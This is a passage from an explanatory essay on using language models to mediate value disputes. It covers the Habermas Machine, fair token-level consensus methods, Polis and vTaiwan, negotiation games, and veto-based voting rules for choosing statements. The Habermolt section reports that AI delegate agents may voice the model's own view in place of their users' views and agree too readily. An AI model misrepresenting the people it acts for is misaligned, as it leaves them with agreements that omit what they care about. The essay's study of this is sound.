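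Researchers disagree about how alike models' answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 models, found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, sometimes in the same words. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that the study used answers to unrelated questions as its baseline. Two metaphors about time will look more alike than a metaphor and a recipe, even if the metaphors express different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas about the same question, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed the original study's main threshold for similarity.

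The objection explains only part of the effect. In the original study, answers to the same question passed the threshold two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label 750 metaphors for time by content, and 80.5% compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, so this is close to the worst case.

KOMBINE has a similar weakness. Its threshold for "the same property" comes from comparing all the properties with one another, and most of those comparisons involve unrelated inventions. Schapiro and colleagues also don't report how often people repeated one another. However, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on legal judgments, cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were substantially more alike than people's, even after allowing for the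 form of the answers. So the concern is real, but nobody has measured precisely how large the problem is for blends.

### From random pairs to values

None of these studies tested a dispute over values, so any lesson for mediators is an inference. Values might be easier to blend than random things. The two parties in the records dispute are talking about the same records, so their positions have more in common than photosynthesis and bread. Values might also be harder to blend, because the inputs contradict each other and the parties can refuse the result, whereas KOMBINE's models were free to drop any feature of a mattress.

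*Evaluating Creative Generative AI with Conceptual Blending*, a 2026 position paper by Xi, Cheng and colleagues, proposes scoring blends partly on whether they preserve the core roles and relations of both inputs. Such a score would be closer to what a mediator needs, but the paper reports no results.

If the abstraction bottleneck does carry over, the main danger is a common principle that only one party holds. Suppose a model describes both parties as wanting society to learn as much as possible from patients' records at an acceptable risk. The research party would agree. But the privacy party asked for a rule against outsiders reading identifiable records, and never offered to weigh that rule against what society might learn. A model could build a detailed and coherent arrangement on this principle, and the privacy party would still find that the arrangement treated breaches of its essential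 rule as a risk to keep within limits.

A better principle is that both parties care about what somebody can learn from a record. The privacy party cares about what outsiders learn about a particular patient, and the research party cares about what researchers learn about patients in general. This points towards a solution, since a table of totals can inform researchers about patients in general without telling outsiders about a particular one.

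A principle like this is only a sentence long, so a mediator can show it to each party before the model elaborates on it. If the privacy party says the principle misses what it cares about, nobody has to argue over twenty pages of detail based on it. The check is less useful if the principle is so vague that anybody would agree with it.

The findings on repetition suggest a limit to what a mediator gains from asking several models. If three models each had a 43.4% chance of finding a valid principle and failed independently, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because models tend to fail on the same pairs, as nearly all the leading ones did on photosynthesis and bread. Asking several is still worthwhile, since at least one model found a valid generic space for every pair in KOMBINE. But someone then has to recognise the valid answer, and the judges'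 record at this is mixed.

Changing the instructions may add more variety than adding models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers more diverse. A mediator could, for example, ask for one arrangement that changes who runs the study and another that changes when patients can withdraw. People are another source of variety. They scored badly in KOMBINE, but their answers used different kinds of concepts and relations from the models' answers. If five models propose the same arrangement for the records, the mediator should not count that as five independent opinions in its favour, especially if the models come from one company.

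## Machines that write group statements and broker deals

Several teams have given language models the disagreements of real people, who could then read what the models produced and say whether they agreed with it. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

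### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member had five minutes to write a private opinion, and these averaged 65 words. The machine then used the opinions to draft statements for the whole group, much as a mediator meets each party alone before proposing terms to all of them.

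It consists of two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The larger one reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group. The smaller one reads each person's opinion separately and predicts how that person would rank the 16. A voting rule called the Schulze method then combines everyone's predicted rankings and picks a winner. The rule keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all of them.

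The machine runs this simulated election several times and shows the group the winning statements. The members rank these themselves, and each writes a critique of the top-ranked statement. The larger model then drafts new statements from the members' opinions, the top-ranked statement and the critiques, and the group ranks again. Finally, each member chooses between the first top-ranked statement and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

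A ranking doesn't show how strongly someone objects to a statement, which a mediator would want to know. A privacy campaigner who puts a statement last might find it slightly worse than the others or might refuse it outright. The machine also has no step for asking people why they hold an opinion, so it receives the interest behind a position only if the person happens to write it down.

### What the groups made of it

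To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The groups chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer (an average of 126 words, against 105), but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional.

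The critiques helped. In three sets of groups, between 64% and 68% of final choices went to the revised statement. To check whether people simply preferred the later of two texts, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which some revisions did not use the critiques. The groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

Members' own positions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after the sessions. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one person changing sides for every five questions a group considered. Agreement did not change in 75 groups that only read and rated one another's opinions.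 It rose similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the procedure matters more than who writes the statement.

A fall in division is good for many purposes, but it doesn't measure whether a group has found a value blend. Follett and the other reader solved their problem by opening the next room's window, and neither changed their mind about draughts or fresh air. They would therefore have scored as badly on this measure afterwards as before, while a group in which the minority gave in would have scored 100.

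Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and economic status. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions and endorsed the statements roughly as strongly as earlier groups had. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change. The second study makes it less likely that the first results came from an unusual sample, though the same team ran both.

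### How much the minority counted

The researchers also checked whether the group statements leaned towards the majority. They used a program that turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they drew a line from "No, I disagree" to "Yes, I agree" and located each opinion and group statement along it. They then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions would match each statement's position.

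The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, exactly its share of the group, and the critiques raised that weight to 0.36 in the revised statements. Members' own views, however, shifted toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

Of all the group statements, 96% fell between the most extreme opinions in their group, and Tessler and colleagues call them a compromise among those opinions. That sounds like the line from 0 to 1 in the records dispute, but the measure can't distinguish an average from a blend. The program would probably rate OpenSAFELY's agreement that researchers should have access to patients' records somewhere in the middle, close to its rating for a proposal to hand over half of them. The only way to tell whether the machine writes averages or blends is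 to read some of its statements.

### Three statements and the opinions behind them

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained the machine's predecessor with the help of 1,524 people. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* includes several of the system's statements next to the opinions that went into them. Like the later machine, it used one model to write candidate statements and another to predict each person's agreement, but it combined the predictions by arithmetic instead of by ranking.

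One of the published statements answers the question of whether to lower speed limits. Bakker and colleagues picked it at random from those with three opinions and some disagreement. The first participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second wanted lower limits because fast driving causes pollution, wastes fuel and kills people. The third thought the limits mostly fine and approved of lower ones near schools and parks. Sorting the machine's answer by origin, as KOMBINE does with blends, gives:

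| The group statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Speed limits are right as they are | Mostly participant 3 |
| Police them more strictly, especially near schools | Participants 1 and 3 |
| Teach people how speed affects fuel use and pollution | The effects come from participant 2, the teaching from nobody |

The inputs don't mention teaching drivers. The model added it from background knowledge of how governments respond to bad driving, which is a modest case of what Fauconnier and Turner call completion. But the addition doesn't reconcile the participants. Two of the three asked for lower limits somewhere, and the group statement doesn't include any. It turns participant 2's reasons for lower limits into a lesson for drivers, and it also drops part of participant 1's demand.

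The statement left out a better compromise that was available in the opinions themselves: lower speed limits in built-up areas, strict enforcement there, and no change elsewhere. This package is sensible, though hardly an invention. It would have given participant 1 everything and participant 2 something, and it fits what participant 3 liked about the local roads.

The second example is about banning smoking in the home, and it comes with ratings. Three of the four participants opposed a ban and one wanted smoking banned everywhere. Participants 1 and 4, who both opposed the ban, also objected to smoking around children. The full system wrote that smoking should be banned in public places but not in the home, which is private. A version without the final selection step proposed a ban in homes with children. On a scale from 1 to 7, the participants rated them as follows:

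| | Ban in public places only | Ban in homes with children |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Participant 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Participant 3 (wanted a full ban) | 3 | 2 |
| Participant 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4 |

The winning statement takes the majority's position. Its concession to participant 3 is small, because smoking in enclosed public places was already illegal in Britain. The statement also leaves out children, the one concern both sides shared, and it contains no new ideas. Participant 2's rating is odd, because they had written that the government has no business banning things in people's homes, then agreed with a statement that does so. A high rating is weak evidence that a text preserves what the person cares about.

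The third statement, on whether the government should subsidise house prices, opens with a sentence in favour of subsidies and then copies one participant's opinion word for word, including a remark about what "I" would want. Four of the five participants supported subsidies in some form. The fifth thought any interference in house prices was unnecessary and would cause many problems, and the statement includes nothing from that opinion.

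Three examples can't establish how often such a system comes up with something new, and a current model would write better statements than one from 2022. Still, the design causes some of the trouble. The writing model learned from statements that people had rated highly, and the predicting model evaluates each candidate by comparing it with an opinion written before anybody had seen a proposal. Such an opinion will rarely mention an arrangement that nobody has thought of, so the predicting model has little information for evaluating one.

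The system used what people wrote. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left out someone's opinion, that person agreed about half a point less than the people whose opinions were included. On questions that divided a group, one of the system's statements got at least mild agreement from every member 41% of the time. The figure was 34% for Chinchilla with a simple prompt and no extra training, so much of the agreement didn't depend on the system's more elaborate design.

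### What the selection step can do

Bakker and colleagues tried several ways of combining the predicted scores. One picks the statement with the highest average score, and another picks the statement whose lowest score is highest. Suppose the predicted scores from three people are 7, 7 and 1 for one statement and 5, 5 and 4 for another. The first rule would pick the first statement because its average is higher (5 against 4.7), while the second rule would pick the other because its lowest score is higher (4 against 1).

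The choice of rule made no reliable difference to how satisfied people were, even the least satisfied. Bakker and colleagues suspect that picking by the average had already raised the lowest scores. The 16 candidates may also have been too similar for the rule to matter, because a rule that favors the unhappiest member helps only if another candidate would make that member happier.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who were on the team that did this work, assess it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They attribute most of its success in winning endorsement to the simulated election. They prefer rankings to scores because people can exaggerate their scores to gain influence over the total, as the parties in the records dispute could by giving everything a 10. They suggest that a different voting rule could deliberately give minorities more influence, and they conclude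 that AI mediation still needs empirical, technical and theoretical advances. They leave the gathering of opinions to others, which is a large omission for a value conflict because the solution may depend on a reason that nobody gave in the first 65 words.

*From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) builds the preference for familiar content into the measurement itself. Three language models led group chats about topics such as climate and clean water. When someone rejected a proposal, the model chose among five strategies, including suggesting a middle ground and reframing the question. The researchers then scored each model by how closely the final proposal resembled the participants' first positions. The house-price statement would score well, at least for the person whose words it copied. Reframing the question is the strategy most like Follett's, but this kind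 of measure will tend to give it a low score when it works.

### Building fairness into each word

The Habermas Machine writes whole statements, then looks for a fair one. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) describes a method that considers fairness while writing the statement. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The method represents each person by a model that has that person's opinion in its prompt. A separate model proposes possible next tokens, and each person's model assigns each one a probability.

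Suppose a statement about the patient records begins "Researchers may", and the parties' models give these probabilities:

| Next word | Privacy party's model | Research party's model | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| query | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| never | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each party has a different favourite, but "query" has the highest minimum. A promising word can lead to a bad sentence, so the program searches several words ahead. It scores a whole statement X for party *i* by adding up logarithms,

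U*ᵢ*(X) = β × (log π*ᵢ*(word 1) + log π*ᵢ*(word 2) + …),

where π*ᵢ* is the probability that the party's model gives to each word after the ones before it, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale. It then looks for the statement whose lowest score across the parties is as high as possible. Blair and Larson found that this did better by the worst-off party than other methods, including the Habermas Machine, though the parties in their method are models that stand in for people.

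The method could produce something that neither party wrote, because the words come from a separate model. "Query" is a small example that points towards OpenSAFELY. But the score measures how likely a party would be to write a sentence, not whether the party would accept it. Opponents are likely to write the same platitudes. Neither is likely to write an unfamiliar arrangement, so it starts with a low score from both, even if both would be delighted with it once someone explained it. Every extra word also lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, which can disadvantage proposals that need explaining.

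Blair and Larson also offer a version that draws a statement by lottery, with the odds set to maximise the product of the parties' expected benefits. Suppose statement A is worth 1 to the privacy party and nothing to the research party, and B is the reverse. The best lottery is a coin toss, worth 0.5 to each, which gives a product of 0.25. If someone adds statement C, worth 0.6 to both, the product is highest when C is certain to win, at 0.36. Neither party would gain by leaving with its half of the probability, which would be worth only 0.5. Blair and Larson prove that no group of any size can gain by taking its share and leaving. This guarantee is strong, but if nobody has thought of C, the method still produces a coin toss that leaves one party with nothing.

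### Delegates that deliberate for people

All these systems need people to write opinions and many need them to read drafts, which limits how many disputes anyone can take part in. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in discussions on their users' behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It periodically checks the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. It then writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own if an important position seems missing. The Schulze method picks the winning statement, as in the Habermas Machine.

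The site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when Low and colleagues examined how well the agents represented people. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. However, only 33 opinions were written after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". A longer memory didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suggest that agents may be expressing the model's own view of a topic instead of the user's.

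In a dispute over values, it would be a serious fault for agents to write the model's usual opinion instead of the views of the people they represent. If the agents of a privacy campaigner and a researcher both did this when discussing medical data, they would agree quickly, but the agreement would leave out what each person cares about most. It might even include an idea that neither person held, but only because the model put it there.

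Other evidence also suggests that agents agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's answer. The agents reached full consensus far more often than the people had. When the comparison matched how much each side took part, the difference was 34 or 44 percentage points, depending on the type of model. The agents' agreement also did not indicate whether they were right. A puzzle with a correct answer is not a conflict of values, but the result is a reason to be suspicious when two delegates announce that they have settled a conflict of values.

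As a safeguard, Habermolt lets users change anything their agent has written and sends them a weekly email showing an action by the agent that may misrepresent them. The safeguard depends on people reading the email, but it partly answers critics of the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that these critics repeatedly say endorsement isn't enough, and that people must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them.

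Agents can write new candidate statements at any time, but until an agent has looked at a new statement, the site places it in the middle of that agent's ranking. If most agents rank the current winner in their top half, even a new proposal that every user would love loses to the winner until the agents have looked at it.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement across ten discussions, with two language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the agents' views and giving policymakers something they could act on. The parties to a value conflict need both, because a statement that nobody can act on leaves the conflict unresolved.

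### When people write the statements

Polis, an online discussion platform, leaves the writing to participants. They post short statements and vote on other people's, but can't reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike, then shows everyone a map of the groups and how much support a new statement has across them. According to MIT Technology Review, people then try to write statements that will win votes on both sides of a divide.

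The most famous case is Taiwan's argument over UberX, an Uber service that let drivers without a taxi licence carry passengers. In the summer of 2015, the civic technology group g0v ran a four-week consultation with about 3,000 participants, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. The consultation helped set the agenda for a public meeting with Uber, government ministries and taxi drivers. Audrey Tang, a programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, wrote an account of the case, which LessWrong lists as *Uber responds to vTaiwan's coherent blended volition*. The phrase "coherent blended volition" comes from Goertzel and Pitt.

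Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* excerpts Tang's account of two camps that seemed hard to reconcile. One wanted Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration, while the other preferred Uber even when there were plenty of taxis. Over the weeks, people wrote statements with wider appeal, and one won 95% support across all groups. *We dream of a consensus-based politics* (2019) gives an English version of it, which says the government should challenge the taxi industry to improve, so that drivers and riders "would enjoy the same quality service as Uber".

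The statement contains an idea that was in neither opening position. One camp had treated Uber as a rival to ban and the other as a service to keep, but the statement treats it as a standard for taxis to meet. A participant thought of this, and the software contributed by giving people a reason to look for it. The setting wasn't neutral, since *Sorting a Public?*, an academic study of the same debate, examines how moderators and algorithms shaped the issue along with users.

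It is more doubtful whether the 95% statement was a blended volition. Goertzel and Pitt wanted everyone to agree that the blend captured enough of the essence of their own view. The statement doesn't cover whether drivers without a taxi licence may carry passengers, the issue that divided the two camps, so both could vote for it and still disagree.

Taiwan's eventual arrangement looks more like a blend. By Tang's account, Uber became a registered taxi fleet that never charges less than the metered fare. Ordinary taxis no longer have to be yellow and can charge more when demand is high. Rural care workers can form co-operatives under the same law and use an app to find passengers. Taxi drivers kept their protection from cheaper competition, riders kept the app, and the co-operatives benefited people outside the original quarrel. Tang also says that a new government set out to cancel Uber's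 foreign investment, worked on a tax case against the company and kept fining its drivers, so it is hard to say how much of the outcome came from the consultation and how much from the fines.

Newer systems divide the work similarly. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person drafts a policy, for example on the minimum wage, and a language model predicts how much each of 90 people it has interviewed would support it. The user can listen to clips of the interviews, change the draft and see how the predicted support changes. Among 44 students, those who could hear the reasons wrote statements that acknowledged more points of view than those who saw only the level of support. Someone inventing a compromise needs a quick way to learn why a draft has failed, and Agora comes close to providing one. Its weak point is the prediction, because the 82% accuracy was measured on policies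 the interviewees had already voted on, and they won't have voted on a new arrangement.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the machine an even smaller role. Before a group discussion, a chatbot spent seven minutes asking each person what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Across 391 groups of three, discussions held after the chatbot session scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher for quality than discussions held after an unrelated video. The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. People who understand their opponents' reasons should be better placed to find a compromise that preserves what each side cares about most, but the quality score covers how people argue and doesn't measure whether they found one.

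### Bargaining over a fixed menu

None of these experiments can say exactly how much each person kept, because nobody wrote down beforehand what each part of a settlement was worth to them. Negotiation games solve that problem. The researcher gives each side a table of points for every possible outcome, the sides bargain, and anyone can add up the result. The records dispute makes a small game of this kind if the points come from the parties' priorities:

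| Issue | Option | Privacy party | Research party |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records | Stay in the hospital, unread by outsiders | 4 | 0 |
| | Researchers hold copies | 0 | 1 |
| Withdrawn patients | Left out of studies | 2 | 0 |
| | Kept in | 0 | 3 |
| The results | Others can recheck them | 0 | 2 |
| | Others cannot | 0 | 0 |

Of the eight possible deals, the best has a total of 9 points. In that deal, the records stay in the hospital, studies keep withdrawn patients and others can recheck the results. The privacy party gets 4 points, the research party gets 5, and each keeps its top priority. The privacy party gives way on withdrawals in exchange for the research party giving way on copies.

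Joint gains, the usual measure of success, can be high even when one side loses what it cares about most, as the table shows. If studies leave out withdrawn patients and the rest of the deal stays the same, the research party loses r1, the one thing it said it couldn't give up, but the total is still 8, or 89% of the best possible. A language model that reached this deal every time would look like an excellent negotiator by that measure. Researchers therefore have to report both the total and how often each side kept its top issue.

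In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), human sellers argued with a buyer with no mediator, a human mediator, or an AI mediator. The main finding was that AI mediators regulate emotion and create value, which in negotiation means increasing the parties' combined gains. Two features of the design limit what the study can show about values. An AI program played the buyer, so one side of each dispute had nothing of its own at stake. Neither the parties nor the mediator received a bonus if the parties walked away, so a seller who refused a deal on principle would have lost money, as would a human mediator who respected the refusal.

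A game with a fixed table also can't test invention. Suppose a model playing the research party proposes r1′, under which each study leaves out only the patients who had withdrawn before it began. Both sides might like this, but it earns no points because the table has no row for it. The cleverest idea in the game, that studies can use records no outsider reads, is already in the first row. Whoever wrote the table had that idea before the bargaining began. If they had believed that researchers must read a record to use it, the table would not have included the best deal, and the players could not have added it, however well they traded.

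## Choosing a candidate without overriding a minority

A language model can write thousands of candidate settlements, whereas a negotiation game ends in one of a few listed deals. Choosing among the candidates requires a rule, and that rule determines how much a small group's objections count.

### Why the Schulze rule favours majorities

The Habermas Machine picks its statements with the Schulze rule, which compares every pair of statements and counts how many voters prefer each. Sometimes the results form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. To resolve this, the rule rates each chain of victories from one statement to another by its weakest victory. A statement wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

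If a majority puts the same statement first, there is no circle to break. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) proves that this statement beats every rival head to head and must win. It wins even if 51 of 100 voters put it first and the other 49 put it last.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that Schulze is a poor rule for finding common ground because it ignores how many interchangeable statements there are. They imagine a model that nearly always writes a neutral summary but occasionally insults a minority. A group sees 99 neutral statements, which everyone regards as interchangeable, and one insult. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins, because the rule treats the 99 neutral statements as one. The Habermas Machine gave minorities their share of influence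 on average, but that average could include a few groups in which the minority had none.

### A veto in proportion to size

In 1981 Hervé Moulin proposed the *proportional veto core*, the set of candidates that no group of voters can block. A group can block candidates in proportion to its size, so roughly 30% of the voters can reject the 30% of candidates they like least, if they agree on which ones those are.

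Chooi and colleagues adapt this to a generator that may never run out of new statements. Let *n* be the number of voters and |T| the number in a coalition T. Let μ(S) be the probability that the generator's next statement comes from a set S. The coalition T blocks a statement *a* if there is a set S such that

- every member of T prefers every statement in S to *a*, and
- μ(S) > 1 − |T|/*n* + ε.

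The margin ε makes blocking harder. With ε set to 0 and a finite list of equally likely statements, the definition is the same as Moulin's original.

Suppose the generator writes ten statements with equal probability for the ten voters above. The three who rank X last prefer the other nine, so μ(S) is 0.9. With ε at 0, they need more than 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so they block X even though seven voters put it first. They could also block a statement that all three ranked ninth. They could not block one that all three ranked eighth, because they would prefer exactly 0.7 of the output to it. Two voters could block only a statement they both ranked last, and a single voter could block none.

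A statement's *critical ε* is the smallest margin at which no coalition blocks it. A lower value means better common ground. For X, it is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

If X is blocked, seven people lose their favourite. *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) measures such losses by placing voters and candidates in a space where distance stands for disagreement, then dividing the voters' total distance from the winner by their total distance from the best candidate. The best ratio that a rule without a lottery can guarantee is 3. For the proportional veto core with *m* candidates, the ratio can reach 2*m* − 1, which is 19 with ten candidates. These are worst cases that real voters may never produce. The paper also analyses a family of rules between the two extremes, in which more protection for minorities means a weaker guarantee for voters as a whole.

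### When the candidates never run out

With infinitely many candidate statements and no margin, the voters can block every one. Suppose everyone prefers statement 2 to statement 1, statement 3 to statement 2, and so on forever. To block a statement, all the voters together need only a set of statements they prefer to it with a total probability above zero, and the next statement is enough.

Any positive ε prevents this. Chooi and colleagues prove that the statements nobody can block then have a total probability of at least ε. In their proof, the voters take turns striking out the part of the remaining output they like least, each up to a probability of (1 − ε)/*n*, which leaves ε after everyone has had a turn.

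No coalition can block a statement that survives. Suppose ε = 0.05 and three of ten voters form a coalition. To block a statement, they must prefer more than 0.75 of the output to it, so that statement and everything they like no better make up less than 0.25. But the three voters strike out 0.095 each, or 0.285 in total, which is enough to strike out that whole remainder, including the statement.

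A modest number of drafts will therefore probably include an acceptable one. With ε = 0.1, 30 drafts are enough for a 95% chance. The Habermas Machine writes 16 at a time, so the chance that none is acceptable could be as high as 19%.

Recognising the acceptable draft takes more work. Chooi and colleagues' procedure collects many drafts, then repeatedly picks a voter at random and deletes the remaining draft that this voter likes least. The number of drafts and questions it needs grows roughly as 1/ε², and no procedure can improve on that rate in the worst case. If half the voters prefer A and half prefer B, the answer can depend on which of the two the generator writes slightly more often, and detecting that difference is like telling which way a nearly fair coin is biased.

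The number of drafts and questions needed doesn't depend on how many voters there are, which helps with large populations, but it is still large. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof requires nearly 11,000 drafts and as many questions. Nobody can pick a least favourite out of 11,000 statements, and asking people to compare two statements at a time instead would take about 58 million comparisons. A model therefore has to predict the answers, and the guarantee depends on how accurate its predictions are.

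### How voting rules and language models compare

Much smaller samples worked in Chooi and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini played 100 personas at a time, writing one statement per persona on a topic and ranking all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. The researchers then gave each method only 20 voters and 20 statements, calculated the critical ε of its choice among all 100 voters, and averaged the results.

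| Method | Abortion | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0026 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0047 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0128 |
| Most first places | 0.0865 | 0.0337 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0180 |
| GPT, told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0101 |
| GPT, shown 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0131 |
| GPT, also shown 20 voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0054 |
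| GPT, shown the topic and 20 personas | 0.0030 | 0.0056 |

Veto by consumption always picks from the veto core of the 20 voters and 20 statements it sees, so it was bound to do well on this measure. Its result is useful because it shows that a sample this small was enough. Counting first places did worse than choosing at random, because a statement can win that way with a few devoted supporters while most other voters dislike it. Borda count, which gives a statement more points the higher each voter ranks it, did best among the familiar rules. Chooi and colleagues suggest using it to choose among the statements in the core when there are several.

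Schulze did fairly well on average. On abortion, its choice had a critical ε below 0.01 in 75% of trials, but about 0.14 for the worst 1%. In those trials, the rule overrode a coalition that exceeded the blocking threshold by about 14 percentage points. Such cases may have been rarer than in real disputes because gpt-5-mini was instructed to write a "bridging statement" aimed at common ground for every persona, so the pool would have contained few insults or ultimatums.

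The language models did much worse when all the voters were conservative personas. In that case, GPT's statements on abortion had an average critical ε of 0.28 when it was given only the topic and 0.11 when it was also given descriptions of 20 voters, compared with 0.14 for a random statement from the wider population and 0.001 for veto by consumption. With only progressive personas, GPT's figures were 0.02 or lower. When asked for a reasonable middle ground, a model seems to aim for a middle of its own, which may be far from the voters' views.

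### What a veto cannot protect

The rule returns a statement even if every candidate violates something a party considers essential, because some statement always remains. Suppose a model writes only two settlements of the records dispute, {r1, r2, r3} and {p2, r2, r3}. Both let outsiders read identifiable records without consent, which the privacy party said it would never accept. The rule still picks one of them, and the privacy party can't refuse both because it can only rank them.

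The veto ignores how strongly people object, because a ranking doesn't record that. Smaller groups can also block fewer drafts. If patients with a stigmatising diagnosis make up 3% of the voters, they can block at most the 3% of drafts they rank lowest. If the generator exposes their diagnosis in 10% of its drafts, they can't block them all.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, address part of this by also asking voters which options they would accept. Voters cannot help block an option they marked as acceptable, and the group may reject every option. But in all nine election surveys they examined, these rules alone admitted at least one candidate whom fewer than half the voters approved of. In the median survey, the least popular candidate admitted had 4% approval.

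Their preferred version compares a coalition's size with the number of people who approve of the option, instead of with all voters. Three opponents facing seven supporters can then block the worst 3/7 (43%) of the options, up from 3/10 (30%). No option passes unless at least half the voters approve of it. A plain 50% approval rule protects minorities much less. In 50 of 319 cases where people ranked AI answers to ethical prompts, that rule accepted an answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional rule.

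Even with a 43% share, three voters who reject all ten statements can't block them all. Dong and colleagues report Moulin's proof that no rule can give every group a veto stronger than one proportional to its size without risking that no statement survives. Voting, like adding up scores, therefore protects each party's essentials only after a mediator has discarded the settlements that violate them, which may leave no settlements to choose from.

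### Who writes the candidates

The definition measures blocking power against whatever the generator happens to write. The four maximal consistent sets from the records dispute show how much this matters. Let the two parties be the two voters, ranking the sets by the priority points they keep, and compare an even generator with a skewed one:

| Settlement | Privacy party | Research party | Even generator | Skewed generator |
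|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1, p3, r1, r2 | 4 | 5 | 25% | 10% |
| p1, p2, p3, r2 | 6 | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| r1, r2, r3 | 0 | 6 | 25% | 60% |
| p2, r2, r3 | 2 | 3 | 25% | 10% |

When ε is 0, a party can block a settlement if it prefers more than half of the output to that settlement. Under the even generator, the privacy party blocks {r1, r2, r3} and the research party blocks {p1, p2, p3, r2}. Both parties prefer {p1, p3, r1, r2} to {p2, r2, r3}, so together they block {p2, r2, r3}. This leaves only {p1, p3, r1, r2}, which keeps both essentials.

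Under the skewed generator, the research party's favourite makes up 60% of the output, so the research party can block the other three settlements. The privacy party would like to block {r1, r2, r3}, but the settlements it prefers to them make up only 40% of the output. The veto core now contains only a total victory for the research party. The parties and their rankings are the same as before, so this change comes entirely from how often the model generates each settlement.

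Chooi and colleagues accept that the generator has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model without the later training that seems to shift models' politics, training one for the purpose, or drawing a voter at random and writing from that person's point of view. Drawing voters at random gives most of the candidates to the majority. If seven of ten voters belong to the research party, about 70% of the candidates will be written from its members' points of view. If each side prefers all of its own candidates to all of the other's, the seven can block everything the privacy party proposes. The privacy party's three voters can influence which of the research party's candidates wins, but they can't get one of their own chosen.

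Low and colleagues let parties submit candidates themselves on Habermolt, which takes some of this power away from a central model. But under a veto core that counts every submission equally, a party could flood the pool with copies of its favourite. Six near-identical versions of {r1, r2, r3} among ten submissions would have the same effect as the skewed generator. The Schulze rule resists this tactic when the copies are exact because it ignores how many there are, which is the same feature that let the insult win.

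### Raising the lowest score

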